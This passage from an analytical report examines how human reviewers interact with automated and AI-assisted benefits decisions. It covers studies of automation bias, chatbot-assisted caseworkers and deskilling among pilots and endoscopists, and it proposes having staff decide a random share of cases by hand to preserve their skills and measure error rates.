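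However, even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking its advice. The researchers call this reluctance to follow an algorithm "algorithm aversion". The professionals rejected much of the useful advice, but the discriminatory advice still influenced them.

This experiment only weakly supports selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in their results, people's own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as with no AI.

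*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. With no advice or neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. They did so even when the AI's preference contradicted common stereotypes, which looks more like automation bias than selective adherence.

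But the résumés were of similar quality, so participants had little reason to reject any particular recommendation, and the bias was visible only across many choices. An official who reviews one fraud score at a time has the same difficulty seeing bias.

### Reviewing the output of language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Los Angeles that came closer to benefits work. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw a suggested answer from a simulated chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

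| Help the caseworkers received | Their average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Chatbot with 53–73% accuracy | 57% |
| Chatbot with 80–93% accuracy | 73% |
| Chatbot with 96–100% accuracy | 76% |

The caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much on some questions and too little on others. On easy questions, which the control group usually got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for those working alone.

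This makes the problem hard to fix with a general instruction. If an agency tells reviewers to be more sceptical, they may catch more wrong suggestions but also reject more right ones. Reviewers need to know which suggestions to doubt, and a caseworker who doesn't know the rule has little basis for deciding.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a language model that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers in unemployment cases. Eight Colorado officials who decide these claims worked on past cases, using the model in some weeks but not in others. They could edit, delete or add questions. Members of the state's quality assurance team then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

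All eight officials found the tool useful, but on average it made no clear difference to quality and saved only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. They spent less time writing but used the time saved to check and edit. The tool seemed to help two officials who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with the tool.

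### What changes a reviewer's answer

An agency can ask reviewers to reach a provisional decision before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved the combined result. Mrs Pell's reviewer would work out from the payslips that her December income was $1,100, and the difference from the program's figure of $2,200 would then be hard to miss. A reviewer who saw $2,200 first might only check that the two payments add up to it. Deciding first also gives staff practice at making the decision themselves, but it takes nearly as long as deciding without the program, so an agency that automated to save time may resist it.

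Time per case probably matters, but these experiments provide little direct evidence of this. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, and the officials in Colorado had no backlog to clear. The closest evidence is about effort and comes from a randomised experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

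This finding is relevant to rules that require officials to give reasons. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override, a practice Green says researchers should evaluate. It could prevent careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of reasons, a tired official will be tempted to agree. An agency could avoid this by asking for brief reasons from the claimant's documents whether the official agrees or disagrees.

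Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the machine, which Australia's aged care assessors lost, but the American judges showed that authority alone does not produce good overrides. In interviews after the European experiment, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, without which a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years. The participants also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

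### When review makes decisions worse

Evidence from Los Angeles suggests a human alternative can be worse than the machine. Caseworkers alone got about half the questions right, while a real chatbot built for such caseworkers correctly answered 76 to 82 per cent of the questions in the same sets. When caseworkers used chatbots that were more than roughly 80 per cent accurate, they scored lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. Magesh and colleagues cite other research in which people and AI together did worse than AI alone, particularly when people misjudged how much to trust the AI.

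Whether review helps depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose reviewers correct 60 per cent of its mistakes but reverse 4 per cent of its correct decisions. The figures in the table are invented.

| Cases reviewed | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 5% are wrong | 500 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 10,000, of which 20% are wrong | 2,000 | 1,200 | 320 | 1,120 |
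| 1,000 appeals, of which 40% are wrong | 400 | 240 | 24 | 184 |

The same reviewers make decisions worse when the program is fairly accurate and much better when it is poor. They also do well on appeals, which contain a higher share of mistakes. An agency with accurate software might therefore get better results by reviewing contested cases than by having an official check every decision, provided people know how to contest a decision.

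Aziz Huq, an American law professor whom Green cites, argued in 2020 against a general right to a human decision. He considered whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and receive reasons, make the state treat them as individuals, or prevent wider harms to society. He concluded that none of these aims justified a general right. He instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would address problems such as bias and unfair procedure in the software itself.

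Huq's approach would clearly help Mrs Pell and others who are paid early, including those who would never have appealed, if a court made the agency correct how the program treats early wages. But the agency would still need people who can decide claims while it repaired the program, and a right to good software does not require it to employ them.

### Discretion and unusual cases

Accuracy is a poor measure of some decisions. The Los Angeles questions each had one correct answer, but there may be no single correct number of hours of home care for a person whose needs vary from day to day. Officials who apply a general policy to individuals have to treat people alike and also respond to circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee. Green thinks there is no objective way to balance these demands. He accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but thinks a person needs to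 make the decisions that require ethical judgment or attention to context.

Unusual facts are another reason to keep people involved. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, gives the example of a lender whose risk analysts review unclear applications. An analyst may notice that an applicant's income changed suddenly because of parental benefits, or that the applicant owns property that could secure the loan. A reviewer can be less accurate than the program on ordinary cases but more accurate on these. However, these cases are hard to find. A rule like Trelleborg's, which sends a claim to a caseworker after a significant change, would miss unusual facts that don't affect the figures.

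People may also accept a decision more readily from a person. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A government can reasonably give weight to this even if its officials make slightly more mistakes than the program. But this justifies using an official only if the official really considers the case, because Mrs Pell can't persuade someone who signs whatever the program produces.

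### Caseload pressure

The Colorado trial gives the best indication of how far experiments differ from ordinary work. The quality team also compared the drafts that officials wrote without AI during the trial with the questions the agency had originally sent on the same claims. It preferred the trial drafts in 56 per cent of comparisons and the originals in 26 per cent. Reviewers in an experiment may therefore perform considerably better than reviewers doing ordinary work. The trial participants may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because somebody was watching.

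Experiments can also make reviewers look worse than they are. The Los Angeles caseworkers had to answer without policy manuals or a search engine, and they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers get distracted on the job too.

Errors were also common in that experiment. The worst chatbot got 21 of 45 questions wrong, so its users had many chances to learn to distrust it. An official who confirms 200 decisions a day from a program with a 1 per cent error rate sees only about two mistakes. After several months, that official may be much less watchful than a volunteer who answers 45 questions once.

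People may also stop using a tool that they used in a trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline in a 14-week Los Angeles pilot that accompanied the caseworker experiment. Caseworkers can ignore an optional chatbot and carry on as before, which officials cannot do when their agency has built the software into every decision.

Some agencies are turning to AI because they already have too few staff. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed American state agencies experimenting with it in benefits work. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that, to clear a backlog, Nevada planned to have a language model read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend decisions to human referees. A referee who agreed could move on to the next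 case, while one who disagreed might have to go back through the transcript.

An agency in that position could measure the effect of caseload itself. It could add closed cases containing known errors to the referees' queue, make sure that no real claimant's decision depended on them, and compare how many errors the referees caught in quiet and busy weeks.

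## Skill loss and deciding a share of cases by hand

The caseworkers in those experiments still did the work themselves. An agency that automated its decisions ten years ago has fewer caseworkers with that experience every year, and those who remain may be out of practice. It could slow this loss by having staff decide a small share of ordinary cases without the software. Studies of pilots and doctors give the idea some support, but there is hardly any research on skill loss among caseworkers. Deciding a small share of cases by hand would also leave the agency far short of the staff it needs to replace the software.

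### Why rare cases need routine practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automatic control fails. Operators then spend most of their time watching, and experienced operators gradually lose their skill. But they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

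Bainbridge thought that knowledge, like manual skill, fades without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute, because trainees can't connect it to anything they do. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

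Suppose the rent-supplement program decides every simple claim and sends only the strange ones to staff. A caseworker who has read thousands of ordinary payslips will notice that Mrs Pell's two December payments are unusual. A newer colleague who has seen only strange claims has no clear idea what a normal one looks like, and may also be slow at the basic calculation.

To counter skill loss, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was not feasible. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

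Her paper is mainly an argument, and parts of it don't apply well to office work. A plant operator may have only seconds to react, while a caseworker can look up a rule or ask a colleague. Caseworkers who are out of practice might therefore still reach the right answer, but slowly, which would matter more for a backlog of 100,000 claims than for one.

### Pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. They flew the simulator with different amounts of automation while the researchers recorded significant errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

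The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the guidance switched off. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. None of the 16 practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one did it in the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew on the wrong heading.

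The researchers also made one altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. Casework is more like these tasks than like handling the controls, because a caseworker has to remember which step comes next and recognise a figure that can't be right.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. They inferred the loss partly from a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their control skills but became much worse at the mental tasks. They also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulator session made more navigation errors. They took this as a sign that pilots lose skills when they stop following what the automation does, but inattentive people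 might make more errors even without losing any skill.

The study also suggests that practice has to resemble the real task. Many pilots turn off the autopilot but still follow a display that shows them how to steer, and Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough to keep their instrument skills sharp. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulated failures, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few problems.

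### Doctors with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes a measurement from before the technology was introduced. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided.

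The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without the software. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

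The result is discouraging for an agency that hopes to preserve skill by deciding a share of cases by hand. In the second period, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without AI. If the software caused the fall, doing nearly half the work unaided did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off, which more practice might not fix.

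But the software may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Doctors may have been more hurried, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced, so something else may have reduced detection.

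Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill and treats this one as an early signal.

A trial in Norway found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. Their rate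 afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was no real change from the first phase once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may also explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might be temporary.

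An agency whose staff decide some claims by hand while a program decides the rest is in a similar position to the Polish clinics. If the program stopped, the agency would be more like the Norwegian clinics. If both results hold, caseworkers might take less care over their manual claims while the program is running, but recover soon after it stops. Neither study tested people who had gone years without doing the work, as many caseworkers at a highly automated agency would have.

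### The thin evidence on caseworkers

The evidence on skill loss among caseworkers is little more than opinion. The Swedish caseworkers who feel that they are losing specialist knowledge may be right, but people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills.

A good test would have the same caseworkers decide a set of old claims without software, once before automation and every year afterwards. Without the first round, an agency whose staff got half the claims wrong ten years after automation couldn't tell whether they had forgotten anything.

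German audits of tax offices are the closest evidence of how officials perform when they have to examine a whole case after working mostly on points flagged by software. The audits exist because German law requires these whole-case examinations.

### Rules that already send cases to people

Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax authorities use software to choose which returns need an official's attention. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that the aim is to prevent tax evasion by finding risky cases. When authorities use such software, officials must fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, check the returns that the software flags, and be able to select others themselves. The random selection does not depend on taxpayers, unlike the free-text field on the tax return.

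The code doesn't define a sufficient number. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the state audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), Rhineland-Palatinate set the share at 3 per cent and lowered it to 2 per cent from the 2018 tax year, in line with other states. Its tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2 per cent is about 26,000.

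The auditors found defects in 60 per cent of 488 randomly selected assessments. In ordinary cases, officials are supposed to deal only with the points that the software flags, and they had examined the random cases no more thoroughly. They took steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and sometimes accepted doubtful claims about the distance to work without a simple check.

This could be a sign of skill loss, but the officials may also have been short of time or unsure what to do. Nationwide guidance specified only a "deeper" examination. The state tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before it trained them on random selection, and that results had since improved. Sending officials whole cases did not ensure that they examined them in full. An agency that wanted its staff to practise would have to tell them to start from the documents and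 give them time to do so.

The Rhineland-Palatinate tax authority told its staff that the random cases were for quality assurance and prevention. Maintaining officials' skills was not a stated purpose. The defects undermined the quality assurance too, because federal and state working groups rely on these cases to improve the software. If officials overlook errors in the random cases, the software appears more accurate than it is.

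American states also review random samples of food stamp cases. Reviewers who had no part in the original decision read the file, interview the household and recalculate the benefit. The federal government rechecks some of the reviews and uses the results to calculate each state's error rate. States with high rates can owe it money. The reviewers get excellent practice at deciding claims, but they are a small, separate group, and the system is meant to measure payment errors.

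Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, so that they keep their skills. This is only advice, but binding rules also require pilots to have recent experience. Casner and colleagues note that pilots may not fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity. I know of no comparable limit for officials who decide benefit claims.

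### A random 5 per cent

An agency could serve both purposes by having caseworkers decide a random share of its cases from the documents. The invented agency handles 100,000 cases a month, so a 5 per cent share would be 5,000. At an hour each, these would occupy about 42 full-time caseworkers. If the agency divided them among 200 people instead, each would decide 25 a month, which would take about a fifth of their time.

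The agency can use the same cases to estimate how often the program is wrong. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, a sample of 5,000 should contain about 150 errors. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 5,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of such samples would give an estimate between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent.

| Share decided by hand | Cases a month | Full-time caseworkers | Cases each for 200 people | Margin of error |
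|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 | 5 | ±1.1 points |
| 2% | 2,000 | 17 | 10 | ±0.7 points |
| 5% | 5,000 | 42 | 25 | ±0.5 points |
| 10% | 10,000 | 83 | 50 | ±0.3 points |

If the agency cared only about measuring errors, deciding 1 or 2 per cent of claims by hand might be enough, because it could combine several months of results. The stronger reason for 5 per cent is to keep caseworkers in practice. Five claims a month seems too few to maintain anyone's skills, but nobody knows the right number. The agency could test this by giving different caseworkers 5, 15 and 25 claims a month and comparing their speed and accuracy after a year.

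The precision depends more on the number of cases than on the share. A municipality with 300 applications a month, like Trelleborg, would draw only 15, far too few to estimate an error rate. It would do better to have people decide a much larger share.

A large agency would also get an early warning of faults in the automated system. With 20 working days a month, it would draw 250 cases a day and normally find seven or eight errors among them. If a bad update made 10 per cent of decisions wrong, it would find about 25. Staff could notice the increase within days if they decided the sampled claims promptly, whereas appeals might take months to reveal it.

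Caseworkers make mistakes too. If they and the program each get 3 per cent of cases wrong, and rarely the same ones, they will disagree on nearly 300 of the 5,000. Somebody else would have to decide which answer is right, and at an hour a case that would take two or three more full-time staff. The comparison would still miss any case where both made the same mistake, for example because the manual and the program contain the same misreading of the law.

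Staff who decide real claims by hand would also discover problems such as an outdated manual, missing records or a lack of legal authority long before an outage, which may be as valuable as the practice they get.

### Random or difficult cases

A random sample gives caseworkers mostly routine claims. They need these to work quickly and to know what is normal, but they get little practice with the provisions that people most often overlook. If one claim in a thousand involves early wages, a caseworker who decides 25 random claims a month will see one about every three years.

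The agency could add difficult claims for this reason, for instance by sending each caseworker two a month with unusual facts. It would have to count these separately, because they would push up the estimated error rate. Caseworkers could also practice on old claims with the names removed and the outcomes hidden. This would delay nobody's payment, though staff may take less care when no claimant is waiting.

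Giving staff only difficult claims would recreate the problem that Bainbridge described. Many agencies already do this unintentionally, because their software decides the easy claims and passes the rest to staff. These agencies mostly need to give staff some ordinary claims as well.

### Hiding the program's result

Like reviewers, caseworkers should normally decide before they see the program's answer. Otherwise they are like the pilots who follow a steering display, and may get practice only at agreeing with the program. Bainbridge observed that plant operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker could likewise copy the program's $2,200 into a form without noticing the amount.

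Hiding the result also makes the error estimate more reliable, but the agency has to hide the intermediate figures as well as the final decision. If the screen shows Mrs Pell's monthly total and hides only the refusal, the official still relies on the program for the step that went wrong.

Once caseworkers have recorded their own decision, they should see the program's result and learn which was correct.

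Responding to the Polish study in a letter of the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that doctors have scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They don't regard every lost skill as harmful, because doctors who search less for growths may have more time to judge which ones matter. Likewise, a benefits agency should care whether its staff know which wages to count, but may not need them to add up wages without a calculator. The Polish researchers answered that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that rigorous trials were the next step.

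### Rotation or a specialist team

A specialist team of 42 would decide 120 claims each a month. Its members would become fast and accurate, encounter the early-wages provision more than once a year, and give the agency the better estimate of errors. But the other staff would get no practice, and the agency could lose much of its skill if a few specialists resigned.

Rotation spreads a lower level of skill among 200 people. They would lose time switching between tasks, and they might treat the sampled claims as an interruption to their main job, as German tax officials perhaps did. But after a failure, the agency would have nearly five times as many people who had recently decided a claim.

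Bavaria decided against specialist teams for its randomly selected tax returns. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), a follow-up report by the state's audit office, the finance ministry argued that other states had no evidence that such teams improved the work. The auditors replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia had them, so the ministry could hardly expect evidence from several states. They insisted that Bavaria improve its handling of these returns in some way, and a parliamentary committee asked the government to report again by November 2024.

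A mixture of specialists and rotating staff seems best for a large agency. Ten specialists could decide 1,200 of the 5,000 claims, write the manual and train new staff. Another 190 people would rotate in and decide 20 claims each. The agency could compare the two groups' results. If the rotating staff found far fewer errors in their random claims, the agency would know that they were not examining the claims properly.

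### Claimants who wait longer

Like people who opt out, sampled claimants would wait longer than those whose claims the program decides. Random selection spreads this burden fairly at any one time, but the same person can be selected repeatedly. Somebody who reapplies every month has a 46 per cent chance of being selected at least once in a year. The agency could exempt people for a year after selecting them, as long as it accounted for this when calculating the error rate.

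Selecting difficult claims to decide by hand is less fair, because people with irregular wages or complicated households would wait more often than others. They may gain more from a caseworker's attention, but the agency shouldn't assume they would choose the delay.

The agency could avoid most of the harm by paying at once whenever the program approves a claim, then having a caseworker decide the claim without seeing the program's result. If the caseworker found that the claimant had been overpaid, the agency could correct future payments and write off the overpayment, except in cases of fraud. If the program would refuse the claim, the caseworker should decide it before the agency sends any letter, and claimants in urgent need should go first. Leaving urgent claimants out of the sample would be simpler, but the agency would then know less about the people most harmed by errors than about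 other claimants.

The Polish clinics did not ask patients for consent to examinations with or without AI, because both were part of routine care. An agency could make the same argument only if its manual decisions were about as good as the program's. It could ensure this by resolving any disagreement between the two before refusing a claim. Sampled claimants would then wait longer but get a more reliable decision than other claimants. The agency should still tell them why they are waiting.

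### From 5,000 cases to 100,000

If the program stopped, the 42 specialists could decide 5,000 of the month's 100,000 claims. The 200 people in rotation could decide 24,000 if they dropped all their other work, including appeals and phone calls. Even then, 76,000 claims would remain after a month, and the agency would need 833 caseworkers to keep up.

The practised staff could train others, however. To reach 833, each of the 200 would have to train about three recruits, while each of the 42 specialists would have to train 19. Training takes experienced people away from claims while the backlog is growing, so the first months would be slow either way. The agency would still be better placed than the Dutch recovery operation, which had to work out how to assess cases while parents were already waiting.
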